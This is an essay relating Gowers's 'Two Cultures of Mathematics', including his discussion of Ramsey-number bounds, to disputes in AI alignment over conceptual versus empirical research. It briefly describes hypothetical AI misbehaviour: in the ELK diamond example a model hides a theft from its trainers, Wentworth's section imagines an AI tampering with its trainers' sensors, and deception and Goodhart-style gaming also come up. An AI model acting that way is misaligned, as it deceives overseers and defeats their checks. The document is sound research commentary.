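# Gowers's "The Two Cultures of Mathematics" and the dispute over theory-building in AI alignment

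## Gowers's essay of 2000 and its defence of problem-solvers

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One branch, agent foundations, is conceptual and mathematical work on what agency, goals and reasoning are, done in the hope that the answers will help with aligning very capable AI. Empirical alignment work consists of experiments on existing AI models. People in the field disagree about how much each kind of work is worth, and between 2020 and 2022 a few of them described the disagreement with two labels from pure mathematics, "theory-builder" and "problem-solver". The British mathematician Timothy Gowers had used the labels for his fellow mathematicians in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000). He was defending the problem-solvers, whereas the alignment writers who borrowed the labels mostly wanted more theory-builders.

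### Two priorities

Gowers took his title from C. P. Snow's Rede lecture of 1959, which deplored the lack of communication between the humanities and the sciences. Snow described literary gatherings where people laughed at the illiteracy of scientists. Once or twice he lost patience and asked them to explain the second law of thermodynamics. Nobody could, and the question was unwelcome. Gowers thought that something similar, and similarly unhealthy, happened within pure mathematics.

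Gowers asks readers which of two statements they agree with more. The first is "The point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better." The second is "The point of understanding mathematics is to become better able to solve problems." He expects most mathematicians to see truth in both. Some problems are more interesting than others because they improve understanding, and if somebody spends years mastering a difficult area and then does nothing with it, other people have little reason to care. But he expects few to agree with both statements equally strongly.

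Gowers's example of a theory-builder is the geometer Michael Atiyah, who told an interviewer in 1984 that he had practically never started out with a particular goal, except to understand mathematics. Atiyah moved around, talked to people, and followed up whatever emerged. The problem-solver is Paul Erdős, who left behind an enormous number of problems, and solutions to many more, but comparatively little theory. Even so, solving an Erdős problem often led people somewhere they did not expect, so Gowers insists that the labels describe priorities. He calls the idea that anyone does only one sort of mathematics "ridiculous". He also claims no credit for the distinction, which others had already drawn. Drossbucket's *Two types of mathematician reference list* (2018) includes Gian-Carlo Rota's division into "problem solvers and theorizers".

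In a blog post also titled *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, the philosopher David Corfield (2007) repeated the caveat and warned that the labels need great care. He gave examples of work instead of types of person: Grothendieck's algebraic geometry and the Langlands programme for theory-building, and Ramsey's theorem and the study of arithmetic progressions among the primes for problem-solving. On this reading, the distinction is between subjects at least as much as between temperaments, and Gowers makes a similar point. He writes, noting that he is an outsider, that progress in algebraic number theory often comes from combining many existing results, so one has to learn a great deal of other people's work first. In graph theory, he says, the basic object is immediately clear, and nobody gets anywhere by sitting in an armchair trying to understand graphs better. The interesting problems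 there are open because the established techniques do not easily work on them. The essay therefore gives no general rule about which activity should come first.

### Atiyah's standard and Gowers's reply

Gowers complains that theory-building subjects were much more fashionable at the time than problem-solving ones, and that their practitioners often regarded them as the "central core" of mathematics, with combinatorics on the edge. Combinatorics is roughly the mathematics of finite structures such as graphs, which are networks of points and links, but he extends the word to cover any problem that one can reasonably attack from first principles. He imagines a version of Snow's party where distinguished mathematicians are amazed that combinatorialists have nothing intelligent to say about cohomology, but turn cold when a combinatorialist asks them an elementary-sounding question about sets.

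To explain the difference in prestige, Gowers asks what makes one piece of mathematics more interesting than another, and he takes his answer from Atiyah. Mathematicians prove far more than anyone can remember. Abstraction and generalisation compress these proofs so that some can pass to the next generation, and the results that last are those that people can organise coherently and explain concisely. A result that solves a very famous problem may be remembered, but if it fits into no larger framework, only a handful of specialists will study it in detail. Gowers concludes that one should think less about a result's intrinsic interest and more about how well mathematicians can communicate it.

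By this standard combinatorics looks bad. Outsiders see many isolated results, each perhaps very ingenious, "but ingenious people exist, especially in Hungary", and nobody will have time to admire more than a fraction of what they produce. Gowers concedes that combinatorialists rarely find a general statement that suddenly puts many existing results in their place, and that most of their results will be forgotten, as in every other branch of mathematics. But he denies that the subject has no structure. Future combinatorialists will mainly want to solve problems, so they will value a result of today if understanding it makes them better at that. They usually get better by learning general principles, which are often too vague to state as theorems. He argues that these organising principles do for combinatorics what deep and very general theorems do for the theoretical subjects.

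Gowers therefore grants Atiyah's criterion. His defence never relies on the idea that solving problems is worthwhile for its own sake, regardless of what anyone learns from the solutions.

### The random colouring

His main example is Ramsey's theorem, which concerns N points with every pair joined by a red or blue link. For any k, if N is large enough, every way of colouring the links gives k points whose links to one another all have the same colour. The Ramsey number R(k) is the smallest N for which this holds.

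An easy argument shows that R(k) is at most 2^(2k). For k = 10 that means 1,048,576 points. Pick one of them. At least half of the others must have links of the same colour to it, so keep 524,288 of those. Pick a second point from those, halve again, and continue until 20 points have been chosen. Each chosen point now has links of a single colour to all the points chosen after it. That colour is the same for at least ten of the 20, and those ten form the one-coloured set. A slight variant lowers the bound to the number of ways of choosing k things from 2k, which for k = 10 is 184,756.

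A lower bound requires a colouring with no one-coloured set of k points. In 1947 Erdős chose the colour of each link by tossing a coin, rather than designing a colouring. Any k points have k(k−1)/2 links between them, so the chance that all the links are red is 2^(−k(k−1)/2), and the chance that all are blue is the same. The expected number of one-coloured sets is the sum of these two chances multiplied by the number of ways to pick k points from N.

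When k = 10, N = 2^(10/2) = 32. Ten points have 45 links, so if each link is randomly given one of two colours, any particular ten points are one-coloured with probability 2^(−44). There are 64,512,240 ways to pick ten points from 32, so the average number of one-coloured sets is 64,512,240 × 2^(−44), or about 0.0000037. If every colouring contained such a set, the average would be at least 1. Some colouring therefore contains none, and R(10) is greater than 32. The same calculation shows that R(k) is at least 2^(k/2) in general. It proves that a good colouring exists without constructing one, and it leaves a huge gap between the lower bound of 32 and the upper bound of 1,048,576.

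Gowers points out that this result is famous for the probabilistic arguments that followed it, not for being difficult, having many applications or settling an old question. Anyone who understands it learns a principle: if you want the largest possible structure under some constraints, and the constraints seem to push the best examples towards an even spread, then a random choice will probably do well.

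The question that met with frosty silence at the imaginary party was how many subsets of {1, 2, …, n} one can find such that any two have a symmetric difference of at least n/3, where the symmetric difference consists of the elements that belong to exactly one of the two sets. It is now easy to answer by choosing the subsets at random. Two random subsets differ in about n/2 elements, and the chance that they differ in fewer than n/3 shrinks exponentially as n grows. With n = 900, Hoeffding's inequality bounds that chance by e^(−50), so one can draw e^25 subsets, about 72 billion, and still expect fewer than one bad pair. In general, the answer is e^(cn) for some positive constant c. Gowers says the problem looks impossible to somebody who does not know the trick.

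Gowers gives other principles of this kind. Concentration of measure is the observation that a function which depends fairly smoothly on many small variables is almost always close to its average. Vitali Milman used it to prove Dvoretzky's theorem, which implies that a symmetric convex body of high enough dimension, however irregular, has a central cross-section of any given smaller dimension that is almost an ellipsoid. Milman chose the cross-section at random. This works because the relevant length depends on many variables and so should hardly vary, even though one would expect a typical slice of an irregular body to be irregular too. The idea then spread well beyond this area of geometry.

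The principles also make proofs short enough to remember. Roth's theorem states that any set containing a fixed proportion of the numbers from 1 to N includes three equally spaced numbers, provided N is large enough. Gowers condenses the proof to a few lines. If the set behaves like a random one, it has plenty of such triples. Otherwise it has a detectable bias, and one can pass to a smaller progression in which the set is denser. For Erdős's bound he remembers only "choose the colouring randomly and do the obvious calculations". He admits that such shorthand helps only people who already have the ideas, though the same could be said of a citation to a big theorem in algebraic geometry.

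### A prediction about R(k)

Critics also told Gowers that combinatorics had no general goals. Number theorists can justify a small result by what it reveals about the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers thought combinatorics had one comparable goal, the P = NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He answers that the other goals are implicit. Certain difficulties keep recurring in a field, and often nobody can turn them into a precise conjecture, so people concentrate on a particular problem in which they occur, and that problem becomes important for more than its answer.

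Gowers's main example was the problem of improving the bounds on the Ramsey number R(k). He asked whether there was a constant larger than √2 whose kth power was still a lower bound, or one smaller than 4 whose kth power was still an upper bound. He had spent many months on this without success, and was "almost embarrassed" to call it a major problem because he knew that many mathematicians would see it as a puzzle. He thought highly of it because no clever one-off trick seemed likely to work, at least for the upper bound. The known proof discards most of the graph and uses only small neighbourhoods of a few points. A better bound seemed to require an argument about the whole graph, for which graph theory had no model, so a solution was "almost bound to introduce a major new technique".

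The base of 4 held for another 23 years. Several mathematicians compared colourings with random ones to reduce the bound by smaller factors, but Campos, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) were the first to lower the base, in *An exponential improvement for diagonal Ramsey*. The table of bounds in *Exponential growth constant for diagonal Ramsey numbers* lists their base as 4 − 1/128, or about 3.992. Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei lowered it to 3.8 in 2024, and Lu and Wang lowered it to 3.69507 in September 2026, in *Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers*. All these bounds hold for sufficiently large k, so they don't narrow the range for R(10).

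The 2023 proof introduced a "book algorithm", which, as Lu and Wang describe it, works with two sets of points and controls the density of red links between them. Other people were able to use the method, which is a fairer test of its novelty than praise, since any proof that broke an 88-year-old bound would have earned some. Campos and colleagues themselves applied it to the version of the problem in which the red and blue sets have different sizes. A larger group that included all four of them then found a shorter proof and, according to the website Erdős Problems, a generalisation to more than two colours. Gupta and colleagues replaced the algorithm with an induction, and Lu and Wang started from that.

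The guess that the argument would have to be global has held up less well. Lu and Wang still move from a set of points to the neighbourhood of one of its members, much as in the old proof, but they also hold a second set fixed. The comparison with random colourings, arguably the more global approach, had left the base at 4.

As for the embarrassment, the problem's standing is no longer in much doubt. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the 2023 proof in 2026, according to the references in Di Braccio and Griffiths's *Decay-Ramsey Sequences* (2026). The proof had already been the subject of a lecture at the Séminaire Bourbaki, a Paris series rooted in the most theory-minded school of twentieth-century mathematics. Wigderson wrote the exposition for that lecture, *Upper bounds on diagonal Ramsey numbers* (2024).

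The lower bound has not improved in the same way. Later work raised Erdős's result by a constant factor, but its exponential rate had stayed the same for almost eighty years when *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers* (2026) appeared in August 2026. *On the lower- and upper bounds of three-colored anti-Ramsey numbers* (2026) still gives the 1947 bound in November. The advances have come where the two sizes differ. Ma, Shen and Xie (2025), in *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds*, obtained an exponential gain when one size is a fixed multiple of the other, and Bradač (2026), in *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers*, determined the numbers up to logarithmic factors when one size stays fixed and the other grows. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of manuscripts that an AI model produced, also has an entry on unequal sizes but none on bounds for R(k) itself. Nobody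 has even proved that the kth root of R(k) converges to a limit, although Erdős offered $100 for a proof.

### Depth and connections

Most papers in combinatorics need little background, whereas a theorem in algebraic number theory may take a good undergraduate years to understand, so some mathematicians consider combinatorics shallow. Gowers replies that theory-builders measure depth by chains of logical dependence, in which Theorem A uses Theorem B, which uses Theorem C. Problem-solvers' results also form chains, but they are connected by shared ideas. Erdős's bound on R(k) does not imply the result about symmetric differences, yet someone who didn't know the random method would have had little hope of proving the second result. These chains can be long, and they make it possible to solve problems that were well beyond the previous generation.

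He then turns to what the rest of mathematics gets out of it. Atiyah held that applications justify mathematics as a whole so long as it remains a connected whole, and that any part which drifts away has to justify itself directly. Combinatorics could do that through computer science alone, Gowers says, and it has uses in probability, cryptography and number theory besides. He doubts that a differential geometer would be impressed, since even the number theory is of the "wrong sort". (Corfield suggests as an example the Green–Tao theorem, that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions.) So he lists seven ways in which an area A can help an area B, starting with the most direct:

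1. A theorem in A has a useful consequence in B straight away.
2. A theorem in A has a consequence in B, but proving it takes some work.
3. A theorem in A looks enough like a question in B that one can adapt its proof.
4. People working on a problem in A have to develop tools in B, and the tools are interesting in themselves.
5. Definitions in B resemble definitions in A, which suggests how to organise B. Some notions of independence, for example, behave partly like linear independence in vector spaces.
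6. Expertise in A gives people habits of thought with which they can contribute to B.
7. A and B are so close in spirit that people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, and many work in both.

Outsiders notice the first two and tend to miss the last four. Gowers had experienced this himself in the geometry of Banach spaces, which critics said had lost its purpose when it broke away from differential equations. He grants that the field had few connections of the first two kinds. He counts concentration of measure under the third or fourth, and offers his own career as evidence for the sixth and seventh. He had recently worked on several problems in other fields without using a single Banach-space theorem, but in ways that would not have occurred to him without his background in Banach spaces. This is the weakest part of his case, because habits of thought are hard to trace and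 talented people move between many pairs of fields, so the last two items could be used to defend almost any field.

### What the division costs

Gowers thinks the lack of contact between the two cultures does practical harm. Mathematicians in one culture make decisions about the careers of people in the other, whose work they are poorly equipped to judge, though he says he has been very lucky himself. Research students can also be pressed to work in the culture that doesn't suit them, especially in departments where a few subjects dominate, and end up wasting their talent.

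Gowers is more bothered by the missed collaboration between theorists and problem-solvers. He had heard theorists say that they had tried all the known tools on some problem and were left with a core that was "essentially combinatorics", by which they meant that it was very hard. This kind of difficulty attracts problem-solvers, but they could not follow the theory far enough to see the core for themselves. He asks problem-solvers to learn a bit of theory, and theorists to be more sympathetic to mathematicians who do not know what cohomology is.

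Corfield wondered whether blogs might be the place for such a dialogue, and one began in the comments under his post. Terence Tao, whom Corfield had cited as representing the problem-solving taste, challenged the blog's category theorists, who study mathematical structures through the maps between them. He asked them to recast in their own terms a basic inequality he used constantly, or at least the simpler fact underlying it, that the square of an integer is never negative. One of them soon supplied a statement about vector bundles that reduces to exactly that fact. Tao thanked him and explained that he had been hoping for a proof and "not just a categorical formulation".

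## How alignment writers took up the two labels, 2020 to 2022

Alignment writers rarely use Gowers's labels directly. Participants in two forum discussions, one from 2020 and one from 2022, apply them to the field, but only in a few sentences, and nobody in either discussion uses them to argue against theory-building. Some readers of LessWrong, a forum that covers alignment among other subjects, already knew the labels. In 2018 Drossbucket had expanded the reference list into a post there, *Two types of mathematician*, which included Gowers alongside Henri Poincaré, Felix Klein and Freeman Dyson. But the post was about mathematicians, and the comments turned to whether algebraists and analysts eat corn on the cob differently.

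### The 2020 answer

In 2020 someone asked on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, how newcomers could tell whether AI safety research would suit them. An aspiring researcher recommended trying it, since many of the papers were free to read. They also thought the field needed theory-builders more than problem-solvers, in Gowers's terms, because it did not yet have well-understood questions and approaches, and almost every researcher had a different view of what was fundamental. In their view, the most useful work would therefore clarify the problems.

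Another commenter wrote that if good work could take months or years, newcomers would struggle to tell from early results whether they were good at it, and that perhaps only people who could tolerate that uncertainty should apply. The commenter expected this to be less of a problem in machine learning safety research than in research on theoretical systems that nobody yet knew how to build.

The answerer agreed about the wait but doubted that it had much to do with the two kinds of researcher. Problem-solving can be just as slow. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's last theorem. But someone who works on a recognised problem knows that others will value the solution, and only has to wonder whether they can find it. A theory is recognised at the end, "when the theory is done and it works".

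That is true of Fermat, but less so of problem-solving in general, as Gowers's embarrassment over R(k) shows. He also warns that in subjects such as algebraic number theory, someone who works alone on a problem for years may solve it and find that nobody considers it very significant any more, unless the problem was very famous. Most problems aren't famous enough for that reassurance to apply.

### Deconfusion

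The 2020 answerer wanted researchers to "deconfuse" the field's fundamental questions. The word comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment before most other people did. Deconfusion means making a muddled question clear enough that people can think about it without contradicting themselves. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained how the institute came to need it in the comments under a post by adamShimi, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021). (adamShimi is probably the author of the 2020 answer too.)

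According to Bensinger, MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one would align a very capable AI, and immediately got stuck on questions about self-reference and counterfactuals. For example, a program that is part of the world has to reason about a world that contains its own reasoning, and compare actions that include some its own code will never let it take. The researchers wanted to resolve such problems and return to the sketch. Bensinger did not expect the eventual approaches to alignment to look like decision theory. He argued by analogy that people who are confused about whether a computer could play chess even in principle are badly placed to look for a good chess program.

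Deconfusion often ends in mathematics, but the mathematics is a tool. Bensinger's example was Judea Pearl's theory of causality, whose notation separates observing that something has happened from making it happen. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Bensinger counted Pearl's theory as deconfusion about causes, and thought "merely formalizing" was a poor description of it. adamShimi agreed, and added that even such a successful theory might not be final, since finite factored sets, a newer theory from MIRI, called some of its assumptions into question.

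On this account, deconfusion is not quite what Gowers meant by theory-building. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand agency because they had a problem to solve, so by Gowers's test they would be problem-solvers. He allows for people in theory-building subjects who "would ultimately like to contribute to the solution of certain problems", but that describes nearly everybody in alignment, since the field exists to solve a problem. Gowers used the labels to describe what mathematicians care about most, while the 2020 answerer was using them for what researchers should do first.

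### The pure mathematician's question, 2022

In 2022 a graduate student in mathematics posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can, titled *What are the coolest topics in AI safety, to a hopelessly pure mathematician?* The student thought safety research would be valuable but could only work on mathematics they found beautiful, and had found none in a semester of machine learning and about five papers. Their research was in graph theory and computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory a problem requires. Both are problem-solving subjects in Gowers's sense.

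A former topologist answered with some suggested reading, including notes on corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. The student found the idea useful but said that "the math feels almost like an afterthought". Someone, apparently the same ex-topologist, replied that such work was "pre-formal math". They said there seemed to be an interesting concept, and the mathematical question was whether anyone could find definitions that captured it and were worth exploring. The ex-topologist identified with Gowers's theory-builder, while the student was "much more of a 'problem solver'".

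The ex-topologist predicted that the field would move from needing theory-builders to needing problem-solvers, but gave no date, and advised problem-solvers who found nothing to work on now to check back occasionally. In the meantime, the student could look at eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the ex-topologist considered one of the best topics and closer than most to needing problem-solvers. ELK is the problem of training an AI model to report what it has actually learned about a situation, when its trainers can reward only the answers that look right to them. In the usual example, a model guarding a diamond can tell that a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera, and the trainers want the model to report the theft even though the diamond still appears on the screen.

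The student welcomed the idea that the answer might be "not yet, maybe later". They said they liked to ask whether an algorithm of a certain speed exists for a given mathematical problem. They were less interested in whether somebody could turn a real-world problem into a mathematical one, and "unfortunately AI safety seems to be a lot of the latter!"

Others in the thread said similar things without mentioning Gowers. One of them described results about debate, a proposed training method where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If the judge is modelled as a polynomial-time algorithm, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This looks like the kind of theorem the student wanted, but the answerer warned that most of the remaining work was not solving fully formalised problems. For example, a losing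 debater might gamble on a risky lie. The model cannot represent that gamble because a deterministic judge's decision involves no chance, so someone would have to find a better model before there was anything to prove.

A few months later another commenter told the student that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson would spend a year at OpenAI. Aaronson was considering three projects: a theory of learning in environments where a wrong query might kill the learner, what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and when weaker agents can check stronger ones. The commenter thought these projects leaned towards theory-building and so would probably appeal less to the student. Gowers might well have put a complexity theorist among the problem-solvers. By this point people were using the labels roughly to mark whether a question already had a precise statement.

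### What the labels leave out

Gowers and the alignment writers took different sides, but each defended work that they thought their field undervalued. adamShimi wrote in 2021 that MIRI had been "pretty much the whole field" seven years earlier, but that experimental work had since "completely dwarfed" conceptual work in researchers, publications and prestige. Their reasons were nearly opposite. Gowers argued that combinatorics already had a structure that outsiders failed to see, while the 2020 answerer argued that alignment did not have one yet. Gowers's essay therefore does not support the view that theory should come first in alignment.

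The theory-builders in Gowers's essay also start with much more material, the proofs of individual theorems, which he calls a "huge mass of raw data". Alignment had some theorems in 2020 but far fewer, so its theory-builders had to work out what there was to prove. Their theories also had to describe real AI systems. Pure mathematicians do not face this demand because, as *Agent foundations* observes, mathematical axioms need not reflect anything in reality.

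The two labels do not correspond to the division between theory and experiment, which mattered more to people entering the field. The 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* presents the main early decision as whether to do empirical work, but mathematicians in both of Gowers's cultures prove theorems and do not run experiments. The difference is also clear in adamShimi's post, which divides research into applied and conceptual. Applied research tests ideas experimentally or adapts existing fields such as deep learning. Conceptual research includes both deconfusion and the search for solutions to the problems that deconfusion has exposed, so someone who tries to solve ELK with pen and paper is doing conceptual research and solving a problem.

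The table below crosses the two divisions. The classification is an editorial one, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it.

| | Conceptual | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory-building** | Finding a definition of corrigibility | Developing a general account of how small language models work inside |
| **Problem-solving** | Working out how long a proof search two FairBots need in order to cooperate | Making activation steering reliable |

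The upper right cell, theory-building with experiments, comes from another answer to the student. Its writer had studied pure mathematics and now did mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a model that somebody else has trained does what it does. The job involved experiments and code, but the writer's team had also produced a general framework for understanding small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

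Both examples of problem-solving come from Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Levine calls the current technique brittle and unreliable. FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate.

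Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, each program will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This reasoning can be carried out in ordinary arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if the statement is provable, then it is true. Löb's theorem says that whenever arithmetic proves this about a statement, it also proves the statement itself. A real program cannot search forever, but a version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with its copy once the limit is high enough. Levine asks for an explicit limit that is high enough.

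A mathematician can start on that question without first deciding what an agent is, and it closely resembles the student's description of a good problem. The FairBot theorem dates from 2014, so the 2022 thread was too bleak if it left readers thinking that alignment had no such problems. Levine also mentions Gowers, but only to set his labels aside, because they classify mathematicians by how they relate to mathematics and the survey is about how mathematicians relate to AI.

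Gowers's observation that people have different priorities and can end up doing work that does not suit them is the part of his account that best applies to alignment. adamShimi reported that MIRI's work had led several people, including adamShimi, to think they needed extremely advanced mathematics to contribute anything. By 2021 the pressure was more likely to be toward experimental work, because universities taught the skills it required and the big machine learning conferences rarely published conceptual work. As an undergraduate, the student of 2022 had worked on problems they did not enjoy, and had been relieved to stop. They wrote that for them "coolness is actually a requirement", since they would not be successful or happy without it.

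## The dispute over whether conceptual work counts as progress, 2022 to 2026

Most participants in the larger argument about conceptual work in alignment do not cite Gowers, and their arguments do not depend on his essay. But they disagreed about how to tell that a subject is making progress when outsiders see little in it worth keeping, which he had tried to explain for combinatorics. Their arguments can be compared using his criteria, which are whether an idea makes results easier to remember and pass on, carries over to new problems, and helps to solve them.

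### How much of the work is empirical

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum discussion that the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover was empirical, measured by both the hours people would spend and the credit they would deserve. She was sceptical of most of the theoretical alignment research she had seen. Her main exception was the Alignment Research Center, but she pointed out that her husband had founded it and said she would understand if others were as sceptical of its work as she was of the rest. Even if the field needed theory most at that moment, she expected this to change, and she compared the work done on optics before 1800 with all the work done since.

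Another researcher disagreed strongly, arguing that five years of empirical alignment work had mostly made AI more capable, and that theory had established that there was a problem to solve. The researcher added that Cotra presumably valued the arguments that had led her to consider alignment a global priority. Cotra said she did, but compared the people who made them to a founder who ends up with about a tenth of a company once it has grown. She also distinguished between describing a problem and trying to solve it. She found the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, much more valuable than MIRI's technical work on topics such as logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

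Gowers's criteria help explain this preference. The orthogonality thesis fits in a sentence, and anyone who understands it can use it against any plan that relies on a clever AI being kind. Logical induction takes far longer to learn, and Cotra evidently doubted that it would be worth the effort.

The criteria are less useful for the empirical work she was defending. She argued that a project such as training AI models to criticise each other's answers could be valuable even if it gave readers no new insight, because the labs would get good at it and could build on it later. In the same way, a company benefits from better management even if its blog post about it teaches readers nothing.

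### Whether theory has to come first

People who accepted the comparison with optics could still say that alignment had not reached the stage optics was at in 1800. Thomas Kwa, who had done research at MIRI, debated this with a commenter on his post about that research. Neuroscientists had told Kwa that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would help them more than a theoretical breakthrough. Researchers who study the inside of AI models already have the equivalent, since they can read every number in the model. Kwa also cited the discovery of DNA's structure. John von Neumann had reasoned from first principles that organisms must store hereditary information digitally, but he got no further, and scientists needed crystallography to reveal the molecule.

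The commenter had studied neuroscience and drew the opposite lesson from it. After a century of ever finer data, many neuroscientists agreed that the field barely understood anything. The commenter blamed a lack of theory, because people usually rely on theory to decide which facts to collect. The commenter had once tried to find out whether the whole cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, but the huge literature on its structure hardly helped, because nobody knew which structural differences mattered. The DNA story also left out Erwin Schrödinger, who had argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal". It had to be stable, like a crystal, but a repeating pattern could not carry much information. The commenter thought his argument had made the search much faster.

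Kwa accepted the correction and suggested that a field can put effort into instruments, experiments or deconfusion, with diminishing returns to each. Physics and biology were both short of theory early on and short of experiments later. AI fits this pattern badly. People are still confused about what an agent is, which suggests an early stage, but machine learning is already a huge field that gets impressive results from engineering without much deep theory. Kwa expected a cure for cancer to come from experiments and engineering because biologists know that cancer is many different things. Nobody knows whether intelligence is also many different things. If it is, much of the work on agent foundations will probably be wasted. If it is more like heredity, there may still be an idea as good as the aperiodic crystal to find.

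### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair explained why he does not run experiments. He wants to understand something in the real world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. The powerful agents he is interested in do not exist, he expects them to be deadly by default, and he thinks that current AI models do not show the behaviour he is trying to explain. He also does not feel short of data, because people already know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out, but do not understand what follows. He compares this to computability theory, and seriously doubts that Alan Turing, while writing his 1936 paper, ever got stuck on a question that an experiment would have answered.

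A reader replied that humans and language models both behave like agents in some respects, and that experiments on the models are cheap. If a theory of agency doesn't help explain either, the reader saw no reason to trust it about the first very powerful AI, which might be just as messy. A theorem stays true whether or not it describes anything, so someone who can't think of a relevant experiment can't discover that a theory is irrelevant. The reader also thought Turing was a misleading example, because people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and because computation may be unusually easy to formalise.

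Someone else defended Altair by listing concepts that came from reasoning rather than data, including Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Schrödinger's crystal. They added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that these ideas had succeeded because scientists tested and repaired them, and that experiments are meant to eliminate bad ideas.

In another discussion, a person who had given a talk on agent foundations in Tokyo made a more specific complaint. They argued that if these theories are supposed to apply to any agent, one should be able to ask which decision theory ChatGPT follows, or whether Claude's weights contain the concepts that a theory of abstraction predicts. The speaker had seen little beyond papers that gave the models decision puzzles and recorded their replies, which requires no theory of agency. They thought a serious attempt would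 be exciting even if it failed, because people would learn why the mathematics did not help.

Turing's paper is weaker support for Altair than it looks. Turing was working on David Hilbert's famous problem of finding a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement of logic is provable. To show that there is none, he had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is. The paper that introduced this definition also used it to settle an open question. He also showed that it covered the same functions as Alonzo Church's definition, which looked completely different. So he did get feedback on his definition, from mathematics. Agent foundations has some precise results, such as the FairBot theorem, but it has no equivalent of Hilbert's problem that researchers could use to check whether they have defined an agent correctly.

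### Rewards for visible results

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth blames the decline of conceptual work on how the field selects people. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

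He adds that people also avoid hard problems before anyone selects against those who work on them. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors its trainers rely on. She wonders whether the trainers could do without accurate sensor feedback, but she can't see where to begin and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, for instance that near-term AI will solve the harder version.

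Richard Ngo discusses Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants of $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI in a 2026 retrospective on the field. One Open Philanthropy staff member said it gave MIRI a modest amount partly because agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that these researchers did not yet take the risk from AI seriously. Gowers had a similar worry about mathematicians judging work from the other culture.

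But Wentworth's model assumes, and does not show, that most alignment researchers are looking in the wrong place. He acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. If the hard problems are out of reach for now, Alice used her time well by stopping. The model also applies to theorists, who can produce a steady supply of theorems about toy agents. Altair's critic had already objected that such toy models leave out the awkward details of real systems and give an undeserved impression of rigour.

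Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped to organise the theory conference ILIAD, was flattered but uneasy when Wentworth praised it as an exception. He considered mathematical work neglected and possibly crucial, but he called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and warned that they would make theory harder to promote. He listed mainstream work he valued, including research on debate, the subject Wentworth had given to Bob. He expected that if theory paid off, it would do so through contact with ordinary practical work. He also quoted a colleague, Adam Shai, who thought that people who disagree with the mainstream should demonstrate their point or, preferably, do the work better themselves.

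One theorist replied that this was compatible with Wentworth's main concern. Mainstream work could be valuable and still need additional researchers less, because so many people were already doing it. Another, less conciliatory, said they had explained to dozens of newcomers why particular approaches would fail, and the newcomers had pursued them anyway.

### Goodhart's law as a test case

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, offered a more concrete defence in 2023. He argued that nobody knew how much time was left, that methods which worked on AI of roughly human ability might fail on far more capable systems, and that people suited to mathematical safety research were often not suited to machine learning. He also claimed that many machine learning projects were investigating problems that foundational research had identified years earlier. Readers noticed that he gave no examples,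 and one thought a few good ones would prove his case.

Manheim then gave two examples. He said that much of the research on the inner workings of AI models was a response to worries about deception, and that goal misgeneralisation "was predicted and investigated as Goodhart's law". A sceptic answered that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law had not been mathematical. Manheim thought this defined "mathematical" too narrowly, but did not mind if people called the work "foundational conceptual research" instead.

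Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. It began with a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a text on agent foundations, explains four ways this can happen and credits them to a 2018 paper by Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, so Manheim was partly defending his own work:

- In the regressional kind, the measure is only imperfectly correlated with the goal. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get some tall players who are not very good.
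- In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.
- In the causal kind, the measure and the goal go together without the measure producing the goal. Good answers may be longer because they are more informative, but padding an answer does not improve it.
- In the adversarial kind, somebody manipulates the measure.

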